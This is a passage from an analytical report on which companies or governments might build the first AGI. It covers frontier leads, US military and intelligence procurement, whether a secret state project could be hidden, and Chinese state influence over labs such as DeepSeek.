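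A lag of five to eight months fits most of this evidence. If it held, the first AGI would not be the only one for long. But the lag is longer than any American company's lead over its rivals since GPT-4, so a Chinese company would have to break the pattern of the last three years to be first.

### Could a small group find the missing idea?

Present methods may stall before they reach AGI, and the missing idea could then come from anywhere. Many people who wrote about AGI in the early 2010s assumed this. Fitzgerald and colleagues summarise one argument for an international treaty, which was that a group could develop AGI in any country with enough research talent and "modest computing resources". They also cite several researchers who thought deep learning was fundamentally limited and AGI would need other kinds of algorithm. As a precedent, the deep-learning boom began with three people in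 Toronto using two graphics cards.

In July 2026 Epoch AI launched a test of whether AI systems get better at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that they struggle to learn from experience. People learn most jobs this way, so a system that can't would probably fail any strict definition of AGI. The result came out two months before GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may do better.

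But progress has not stalled so far. The best score on Epoch's index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Models without this technique have improved by only 6 points a year. The faster progress needed a new idea, and OpenAI, which was already at the frontier, brought it to market. The steady rise still can't rule out a missing ability, because an index only reflects what its tests measure.

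Even if a small group has the crucial idea, it may not be the one to build AGI. Google bought the Toronto researchers' start-up the year after their breakthrough. Once a company with a hundred times the inventors' compute learns about a new method, it can usually get more out of it than they can.

A small group would therefore have to find a method that works on little compute and keep it secret until the system was finished. Recent progress makes the first condition more plausible. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with just over a quarter of GPT-4's estimated training compute, and less than three years after GPT-4's release it scored 22 points higher. If the compute needed keeps falling like this, a university will eventually be able to afford to build what only OpenAI can afford to build now. By then, however, the large companies will have had the same method and far more chips for years, so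 a small group could plausibly find the missing idea but is unlikely to build the first AGI.

### Short leads and stolen weights

Another objection is that a lead today is weak evidence of who will be ahead when AGI arrives. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days.

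This makes it foolish to be confident that any one of the three will be first. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that some company will be first, because the lead has passed from one company to another and never to a university or a government laboratory.

Copying could do more damage, because training on a leader's outputs is cheap and hard to prevent while the leader sells access to them. But a rival has to wait until the leader releases something, so copying can close the gap without putting the rival ahead. In the fastest Chinese catch-up on record, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and it scored above o1-mini, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. This looks like quick following, whatever mix of copying and original work was behind it.

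Stealing the weights would be more serious because the thief would not have to wait for a release. A company may use its best model internally for months before selling it, and a thief who took it during that time would be ahead of every public competitor. The thief would still be second, since the victim built the system first and keeps its own copy. To move ahead, the thief would need enough chips to run the model at scale and enough skilled people to improve it. An intelligence service backed by a large state is most likely to have both, so theft is mainly a way for a government to catch up with a company.

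### Could a state build its own?

The surveys contain little evidence that governments have tried to build AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues found only two projects that were entirely within a government, both at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The European Commission gave large-scale support to one of the Lausanne brain simulations, the Human Brain Project, hoping to revive the European economy. The Human Brain Project was among the largest AGI projects in the world in 2020, but brain simulation has not produced a contender to build the first AGI.

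This record shows a lack of interest more than a lack of ability. If xAI could get close to the frontier in about two years, a rich state could in principle do the same. It could buy chips from the same suppliers and start from an open model instead of from scratch. Hiring would be harder, because the people it needs already work for companies that can pay far more than a civil-service salary.

The companies' models would also keep improving while a state tried to catch up. If the state took two years to match today's best model, the frontier, rising 14 points a year, would by then be 28 points higher, which is more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. To be first, the state would have to improve faster than the companies for years, and no public programme has yet shown that it can. The premise that no state can assemble the ingredients faster is therefore probably true for a state that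 starts now and builds its own laboratory.

A state could take charge of a company that already has the chips and the staff, rather than build its own AGI.

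## American military and intelligence programmes

The American armed forces and intelligence agencies have large budgets and obvious reasons to want AGI, but there is no public evidence that any of them is building it. They buy models from companies and adapt them. A classified project could still exist, and how likely that is depends partly on how well the government could hide one.

### Buying and adapting

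In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The CDAO (2025) called this a "commercial-first approach". The contracts were for "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a multi-step task, not for training new models from scratch. The Pentagon may spend up to $800 million across the four contracts.

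In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The Pentagon then fell out with Anthropic over limits on how the military could use the model. On 1 May, the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the War Department, announced agreements to put eight companies' products on classified networks. Of these, OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Reflection develop models, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle mainly supply chips and computing.

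The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by September (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, because any model might fall behind the frontier. His reasoning also counts against a military laboratory, because an army that had spent billions on its own model would find it harder to switch to a better one than an army that buys from companies.

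The Pentagon runs a platform for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, that gives staff access to several companies' models. The War Department said in May that 1.3 million people had used it in five months and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks. But an official told Vincent in September that he couldn't build agents on the platform. He said he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. The department and the official may mean different things by "agent", or some staff may have tools that others lack. Either way, the military can do much less with the same companies' models than ordinary paying customers can.

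The army's own AI work consists largely of adapting purchased models to particular jobs. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an agent, built in a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another army tool is a chatbot that tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Their tasks included identifying targets and processing surveillance, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, and the GAO had no reason to pick the most secret projects.

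The intelligence agencies also seem to be customers. A House committee approved a bill for 2027 that would greatly increase funding for access to frontier models in intelligence collection and cyber operations, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. Lawfare reports that Congress told the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage. The NSA also runs voluntary tests of companies' models under an executive order of June 2026. In October, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, took over the White House's AI portfolio (DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). His appointment gives the intelligence agencies more say over policy but does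 not give them a laboratory.

### Research and planning

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank that wants the government to do much more, said in a January 2025 memo that the United States had no explicitly named national AGI programme. SCSP's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* suggests that the most ambitious effort so far was AI Next, a $2 billion campaign that DARPA announced in 2018. AI Next funded work on common sense, reasoning from context and systems that can explain their decisions. A general system would need these abilities, but DARPA funded many separate research projects rather than one large model. IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, has mostly worked on narrower problems. Its TrojAI programme, for example, looked for ways to detect backdoors that attackers have hidden in models.

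The Energy Department is a more plausible builder than either, because its national laboratories design nuclear weapons and already run some of the world's fastest supercomputers. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the department to start the Genesis Mission, which is meant to combine the laboratories' computers and scientific data to train models for research. A month earlier the department, Nvidia and Oracle had announced plans for a machine at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago with 100,000 advanced AI chips, about as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. If the department finishes the machine and uses all of it for one training run, it will have enough chips for a serious attempt at a frontier model. But the mission's stated purpose is science, and many research groups will want time on the machine.

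Congress has asked the Pentagon to plan for AGI, though not to build it. The defence authorisation act for 2026 required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, with the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as co-chairs. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) lists its duties:

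- write a policy for evaluating and adopting systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence";
- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI;
- assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and plan defences;
- work out how commanders could keep control of such systems and override them;
- estimate the money, staff and infrastructure that military AI will need.

The committee must meet at least once a quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and its mandate ends eleven months later. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced any meetings or findings. The committee's estimate of resources could support a proposal to build AGI, but most of its other duties suit a buyer that expects others to build it. Senator Mike Rounds's original bill called it the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (Rounds (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence Steering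 Committee*), but Congress chose a vaguer name.

### The case for a military builder

A military might want its own AGI because it could use the system without revealing that it exists. A company, by contrast, has to sell its model to pay for it, and a public release shows rivals what is possible and lets them train on the model's outputs.

Armed forces can also pay for things that will never earn money, such as the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford*, which cost the US Navy about $13 billion. A company's investors may lose patience if AGI takes five years longer than planned, whereas a state that believes its survival is at stake may spend more. When a project is urgent, governments can also bypass obstacles that slow companies down. The SCSP memo proposes a large AGI computing cluster on a military base, under a general, partly because permits and construction would go faster there.

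AGI could also be valuable as a weapon. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Marine Corps' university press, calls it "the ultimate asymmetric weapon". He borrows a comparison with the hydrogen bomb, which made a single weapon more destructive than all the bombs of the Second World War together. He argues that AGI could be copied and used to improve itself, so a country without it would have no defence. The SCSP memo calls for giving the president options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" hostile AGI systems. A military that built its own AGI wouldn't need anyone's permission to use it this way, whereas a company might refuse to help. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*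 (2026).

These are decent reasons for a state to want control of an AGI, but most don't require government staff to train one. In Zweibelson's fictional scenario, OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026 and the government seizes it the next year. The SCSP memo models the base on Operation Warp Speed, in which the government paid for Covid vaccines and organised their delivery while companies developed them. The memo describes its proposed programmes as "dedicated to acquiring AGI platforms and applications".

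Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, takes a similar position in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a speech from May 2025 (Beall, 2025). He thinks the United States may have only a thousand days to get ready, and groups his recommendations under three verbs. "Protect" covers tighter export controls, better security at AI companies, plans to deter attacks on data centres and researchers, and research into making AI do what people intend, which he wants to fund on the scale of the Manhattan Project. "Promote" means getting AI to soldiers and intelligence analysts much faster. "Prepare" means classified testing of companies' models, early warning of foreign AGI programmes and, eventually, a treaty with China.

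Beall is unusual in being alarmed about China while also believing that nobody yet knows how to build advanced AI that people can reliably steer. If he's right, a military crash programme would produce a system its owners couldn't control. He says nationalisation and a "Manhattan-scale project" may become necessary, but only if private AGI threatens the constitutional order. For now he wants technologists to take positions of authority in government, which would make the Pentagon a better customer and supervisor, and would also give it some of the staff it would need if it later decided to build AGI.

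### The case against

Pay is an obvious problem, because most civil-service salaries stop at around $200,000 a year and the best AI researchers earn many times that. The Pentagon has trouble filling even ordinary AI posts. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that its office for responsible AI had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026. This is weak evidence about pay, because the Pentagon's leaders have played down caution about AI and may not want the office to grow. The government can also avoid its own pay scales by hiring a contractor, as it did at Los Alamos, and the obvious contractors for AGI are the companies that already lead the field.

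Procurement is slow even when the product exists. In June OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). OpenAI released Astra three days later. Most leads at the frontier since 2024 have lasted three months or less, so similar delays would be serious for a laboratory that had to order chips and software through the same system. Congress has given the Pentagon more flexible buying powers, but lawmakers worry that it doesn't use them (Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). An emergency would speed up procurement more easily than it would increase the supply of researchers, since governments at war have often suspended their purchasing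 rules.

A military project would also compete for chips with the companies, which order years ahead. The government can legally put its own orders first on national defence grounds, but the chips it took would come out of the American companies' supply. If those companies were ahead of the military project, this would slow the leading American efforts to help a weaker one.

The armed forces may also not want a general system for most purposes. A commander who uses AI to pick out targets needs to know how often it will be wrong, which is easier to measure for a tool with one job. Even for the ten mostly narrow projects the GAO examined, six of the officials in charge said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. In his January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth calls for an "AI-first"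 force, but he expects the progress to come from "commercial AI innovation" (GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*).

### Could the government hide an AGI project?

All this evidence is public, so it would not include a secret project. The usual reply is that a project able to compete with the leading companies would be too big to hide, because it would need chips, electricity and well-known researchers.

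The Texas site where OpenAI trained Astra, with its 100,000 or more chips, gives a rough idea of the size. Assume that each chip needs about 2 kilowatts once the servers, network and cooling are included. The site then draws

$$100{,}000 \times 2\ \text{kW} = 200\ \text{MW}$$

which is about as much as 160,000 average American homes. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips alone cost $3 billion, nearly four times the combined ceilings of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts. The true figures could be half or twice as large. They also cover only the site of one training run, and a leading company needs more chips for experiments.

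| What the project needs | Rough amount | Who might notice | Possible cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000, costing $3 billion | The manufacturer, its suppliers, congressional budget staff | Orders through a cloud company |
| Electricity | 200 MW | The utility, neighbours, anyone with satellite images | A declared data centre with another purpose |
| Researchers | Probably hundreds | Former colleagues, rival employers | A contractor's ordinary AI team |

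The NSA's data centre in Utah shows that a building of this kind is hard to conceal. It draws about 65 megawatts, a third of the estimate, and journalists described it at length before it opened, though they knew much less about what the agency would do inside. Beall points out that nuclear weapons need enrichment plants and leave radiation behind, while the computers and electricity for AGI exist in dozens of facilities around the world. An observer who finds a new data centre can't easily tell what it's for.

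The agreements of May 2026 make this harder still. The agencies now have an ordinary reason to want big classified data centres, because they need somewhere to run the models they buy. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also have commercial orders large enough to hide 100,000 chips in. So tracking chips and electricity would show that the government has a lot of computing power, but not necessarily that it is training an AGI.

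The researchers would be the hardest part of a secret AGI programme to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Leading AI companies already publish little, so silence would be less revealing now, but people who train frontier models know one another and their employers compete for them. If a hundred of them left for a secret government project, the companies would notice within weeks. The government could instead train its own people, including some of the many mathematicians at the NSA, but they would have to learn from scratch what the companies have spent years and billions of dollars finding out.

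A smaller project would be easier to hide. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored Grok 4 with about 1% of Grok 4's estimated training compute. On the assumptions above, 1% of the Texas site is 1,000 chips and 2 megawatts, which would fit in an ordinary office building. However, Moonshot was using methods that larger companies had already tested. A secret project of that size could probably match last year's best models, but it would need some advantage the companies lack to reach AGI before them.

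### Secret ideas and secret training

A secret discovery could provide such an advantage, and British intelligence once made one. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued that this wasn't necessary in principle, and in 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method. The receiver multiplies two very large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use it to encode a message, but decoding the message requires the two primes, which would take impossibly long to work out from the product.

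In 1973, a few people at GCHQ worked out an encryption method with pencil and paper. Three researchers at MIT discovered essentially the same method in 1977, and it became a foundation of internet security. GCHQ kept its earlier discovery secret until 1997, and almost nobody outside the intelligence agencies knew about it before then.

The same thing could happen in AI if an agency found a method that needed a hundredth of the usual computing. A thousand chips would then do the work of a hundred thousand, and the argument from footprint would fail. But GCHQ made its discovery in 1973, when most serious work on codes took place inside intelligence agencies and very few academics studied the subject. Most leading AI researchers now work for companies, so a company is more likely to find the method first. An AI method also needs testing at increasing scale before anyone can trust it, while Cocks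 could check his idea on paper.

A military could also skip most of the work by starting from a model that a company has already trained. This is the more realistic exception, because the Pentagon has discussed something close to it. Until 2026, language models on classified networks could process secret documents but were not trained on them. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes plans to let companies train military versions of their models on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The companies would train a copy of the model in approved data centres. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with security clearance. Officials wanted to try the process on unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images.

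The extra training could be small enough to hide. If it took 5% of the computing that went into the original model, 5,000 chips and 10 megawatts would be enough to finish it in the same time as the original training. The military would not need to hire a hundred famous researchers away from companies, because the weights would already contain the company's work. The finished weights would probably have to stay in the classified data centre, because a trained model can reveal parts of its training data. The military would then hold the only copy, even if a company's cleared staff had done the training.

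Whether training a commercial model on classified material could produce the first AGI depends on the definition. If AGI must exceed human level on nearly all cognitive tasks, secret reports are unlikely to raise a model to that level, because they would teach it a lot about war and foreign governments but little about law or biology. Gubrud's 1997 definition includes use in nearly any phase of military operations, and under that definition classified training could supply what a commercial model lacks. Even then, the company would have its original model and would probably be training a better one. A military version is most likely to be first if the company's model is already very close to AGI and the missing part is something only the military can teach.

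## China and other governments

China has public laboratories that openly aim at AGI, and a state fund votes as a shareholder in DeepSeek. But private companies train the country's best models. Specialists disagree about whether the Communist Party wants AGI or mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals. Most other governments are trying to host American systems or to depend on them less.

### Plans, funds and free computing

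In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a global leader in AI by 2030. *Intelligent everything*, from the United States Studies Centre, says the AI Plus initiative of August 2025 continues that strategy but concentrates on putting AI to use. *China's next five-year bet*, from MERICS, lists targets of 70% penetration for AI devices, agents and applications by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Progress will be hard to check because a factory with one chatbot might count as much as one run by agents.

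China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, in March 2026. Officials' budgets and incentives follow these plans, so a new phrase in one can change what gets funded. In Euclera's translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*, the government commits to building a nationwide computing network, encouraging public purchases of computing services, and studying the feasibility of "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters". A feasibility study doesn't commit anyone to building such a cluster, but the state would need one more than anything else if it wanted to train an AGI itself.

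China's state investment funds prioritise chips. The third phase of the main semiconductor fund raised $47 billion in 2024, according to Exame's *Fundo estatal da China quer liderar rodada que deve avaliar DeepSeek* (2026). The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, set up in early 2025, has $8.8 billion (Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026)).

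A broader estimate is that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to Enikos' *Το σχέδιο του για να κατακτήσει το μέλλον της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of a New York Times article. That is less than $8 billion a year on average, and most of those years came before ChatGPT, so probably little of the money paid for large language models. The government and state banks committed hundreds of billions more in 2025, though that money has not necessarily been spent.

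Cities and provinces add their own support. Enikos describes a technology park outside Beijing where the city gives companies free computing worth tens of millions of dollars. Anhui province offered some winners of an AI competition multimillion-dollar subsidies if they set up there, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. This support helps start-ups, but it spreads chips and money across many places, while a frontier training run needs them together.

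Public money matters more in China because private investors have been cautious. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described Chinese venture capital as "dry" and expected the government to miss its AI Plus goals as a result. DeepSeek's fundraising in 2026 suggests that the shortage has eased, at least for the best-known company.

China can't easily buy the advanced chips it lacks, with either public or private money. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that chips and memory are now the binding limit on Chinese AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips, but electricity can't replace chips it doesn't have. Qian thinks American observers often mistake Beijing's stated ambitions for achievements. She also reports that salaries at Chinese AI companies are roughly an eighth of those at American ones,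 a gap that a determined government could close much faster than the gap in chips.

### Laboratories that aim at AGI

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in 2020 with backing from the city and two national ministries. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer-vision researcher who returned to China from the University of California, Los Angeles, founded the institute and directs it. He wants to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of a person, and he doubts that large language models will achieve this. In 2024 the institute presented Tong Tong, an AI agent modelled on a small child. It operates in a virtual home and sets its own tasks, such as wiping up spilled milk.

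SCSP counts BIGAI as one of two Chinese national programmes that openly aim for AGI. The other is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which does basic research and trains researchers. In 2021 BAAI presented Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Tang Jie, who led the work, also co-founded Zhipu, now one of China's leading AI companies. Like DARPA in the 1970s, BAAI was an early public sponsor whose researchers went on to build companies.

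None of the five Chinese contenders to build AGI is a public laboratory. BIGAI would become more important if language models stopped improving and Zhu's approach worked, but larger companies could then copy his approach.

### Does Beijing want AGI?

The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that AGI is a top priority for the Chinese Communist Party and that the central government sees frontier research and industrial use as parts of one strategy. It cites China's 2017 national AI plan, which lists theories of "general" AI among its research topics, and a 2018 speech in which Xi Jinping urged scientists to explore AI's uncharted frontiers. In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, Xi told the Politburo to seize the opportunity and "win the advantage" in AI. Local governments were more explicit about AGI. The city of Beijing's 2023 measures included "exploring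 new paths toward AGI", and Shanghai divided AGI into subfields for its own programme in 2025.

Much of this case depends on how to translate one Chinese word. *Tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (AI Safety in China, 2026) explains that the usual term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general artificial intelligence" and need not have the connotations of the English term. Officials also use *tongyong* to distinguish general-purpose language models from models for one industry. More than 300 teams entered Anhui's competition in applications of "general" AI, and it's very unlikely that all of them were trying to match the human mind. Jamestown concedes that Xi didn't use the term in 2018.

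China's new five-year plan includes a clause on "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) translates "general AI" as "artificial general intelligence". AI Safety in China considers the wording deliberately cautious, because "exploring pathways" doesn't imply a deadline or confidence in any one method. Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

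Two other passages are more revealing. In one, the government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and a few other fields, but AI models are not on the list. This suggests that if China has a crash programme, it is for chips. In the other, the government says it intends to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". That gives Jamestown some support, although the system appears under brain science, in a long list of projects that includes fusion, asteroid defence and a deep-sea station.

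VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes a government preoccupied with state control and adoption. China has a shrinking population and 19% youth unemployment, so its leaders have urgent uses for robots and reasons to worry about unrest. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also finds that China's plan favours broad deployment over a narrow focus on frontier research. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the idea of a two-country race to AGI misleading. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and robotics, and talk less about AGI than American companies do. It names two exceptions, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu, who run two of the five contenders.

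This evidence is inconclusive because a country short of chips would look for efficient methods and for uses that don't need huge data centres, whatever its goals. Brookings itself says that necessity explains part of the Chinese approach.

Beijing's treatment of foreign chips is a better test of how soon it expects AGI, because there it had a choice. When Washington allowed sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers. If it had expected AGI within two years, it would probably have bought every chip it could get. It may have expected a longer race, or feared that Washington would cut off supplies halfway through.

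Chinese officials take very capable AI seriously. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described AI as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). The internet regulator warned in its 2025 safety framework that AI might suddenly become much more intelligent, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. But Mint found that some engineers at Chinese AI companies consider such threats distant, because their companies still trail American ones.

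The Wire China argued in 2026 that strong new models from Moonshot and Zhipu had surprised people who took Beijing's interest in deployment as proof that Chinese laboratories weren't aiming for the frontier. That is a fair correction about the companies, but the models are weak evidence of what the state intends. Beijing seems to want AGI as one possible result of a broad build-up, and has not yet committed the resources that a race for it would require.

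### Is DeepSeek a state project?

DeepSeek is the best case for studying the line between a Chinese company and a state-led project. Until 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it with money from his hedge fund. In June 2026 it raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including about 20 billion yuan from Liang, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). All outside investors except the state AI fund had to buy into a partnership that Liang manages, with no voting rights and no right to sell for five years. The state fund invested directly and kept its voting rights.

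In October DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more from investors including some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions (The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*). All the money in the state AI fund would have covered little more than half of this.

The table applies the 50% test of control to DeepSeek.

| Decision | Who appears to make it |
|---|---|
| What to research | Liang, who told investors that AGI comes before short-term profit |
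| Whether to publish the weights | Liang, who plans to keep releasing open models |
| Which chips to use | The company, within import limits and under official pressure |
| What a chatbot may say about politics | The state, through its censorship rules |
| Whether key staff may travel abroad | The company and the state |
| How to raise money | Mostly Liang, though the state fund has votes |

In *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, Jiang (2026) also concludes that Liang strengthened his control of the company. On this evidence, DeepSeek is not a state project, though the state has far more influence over it than an ordinary regulator would.

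State influence is strongest over chips. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that China's leaders have pressed AI laboratories to use domestic hardware but have not put similar pressure on how they train their models. DeepSeek's V4 runs on Huawei chips. State influence can slow a company down as well as help it. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train an earlier model on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia.

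The travel limits are harder to interpret. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and other outlets reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Such restrictions protect secrets and keep talent in China, but they don't determine which models developers train.

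Counting decisions also misses the power the Party holds in reserve. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, and a founder who refused a direct order from Beijing would have little hope of winning in court. Liang controls DeepSeek only as long as the Party lets him. Good evidence that he had lost that control would include an order to stop publishing weights, a decision to send the best chips to one laboratory, a forced merger of several companies' research teams, or the arrival of state-appointed managers. Outsiders would find the order to stop publishing weights the easiest to notice.

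### The People's Liberation Army

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), also want AI. According to the defence publisher Janes, the new five-year plan prioritises the PLA's shift towards "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and unmanned systems. Civilian and military work can take place at the same site. The Beijing technology park that offers free computing also displays chips designed for nuclear missiles.

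Most of what outsiders know about the PLA's language models is about how it adapts existing ones. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built an intelligence tool on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta. In 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services, but didn't publish the evidence. If these reports are typical, the PLA, like the Pentagon, starts with models that companies have trained.

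A Chinese project would be easier to hide than an American one in some respects. The state owns the main electricity companies, local reporters can't investigate freely, and the government can stop researchers who join a secret programme from leaving the country. But the shortage of chips would make a large project harder to hide. If the PLA took enough advanced chips for a training run like Astra's, Chinese companies that already have too few would have even fewer, and the US government watches the supply closely. As in the United States, a project to adapt a company's model would be easier to hide than one to train a new model.

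### The Trump–Xi meetings

How far the Chinese government goes may depend partly on the US government. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks in November (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Trump ruled out closer cooperation, saying the United States was at least a year ahead and he was "not looking to open it up". Before the two met again, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the AI talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

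Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The state-owned Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The meeting produced few concrete results. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that Beijing's official account did not mention chip controls, and that a new American limit on China's access to AI chips took effect the same day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes a consultant who thought farm trade would be much easier to settle than AI.

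Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had also issued rules restricting remote access to some advanced chips. Chinese companies that can no longer rent computing power abroad will need more of it at home, where the state has a larger say in who gets it. American export controls may therefore slow China's companies while bringing them closer to the government.

### What other governments can supply

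No other government has a company at the frontier under its own control, but several can provide something that a frontier developer needs.

| Government | Main assets | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Capital, energy, land | Host frontier systems |
| European Union | Public money, researchers, a large market | Avoid dependence |
| Britain | Researchers, expertise in testing models | Host companies and influence them |
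| Japan | Capital, chipmaking materials and equipment | Avoid dependence |
| South Korea | Memory chips, large industrial companies | Build models close to the frontier |
| India | Engineers, users, many languages | Avoid dependence |
| Russia | Energy, mathematicians | Avoid dependence under sanctions |

The Gulf states can offer the most. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about 25 times the estimate for the Texas site where OpenAI trained Astra. OpenAI is a partner in the first large project there, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, has invested in both OpenAI and xAI. Saudi Arabia launched a state-owned AI company, Humain, also in May 2025. Both countries have trained models, with particular attention to Arabic, but these are well behind the frontier.

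A Gulf state could pay for and house the first AGI without controlling it, because the advanced chips need American export licences and American companies supply the models. The host's main advantage is physical possession of the machines, which would matter a great deal if the partners fell out.

The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it wanted to raise €20 billion for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. One gigafactory could in principle support a training run like Astra's, but the EU wants many companies and researchers to share the facilities. France's Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of language models, is not among the ten leading contenders. The plan makes more sense as insurance than as an attempt to build the first AGI, because it would let European companies run and adapt good models if American suppliers raised prices or cut them off.

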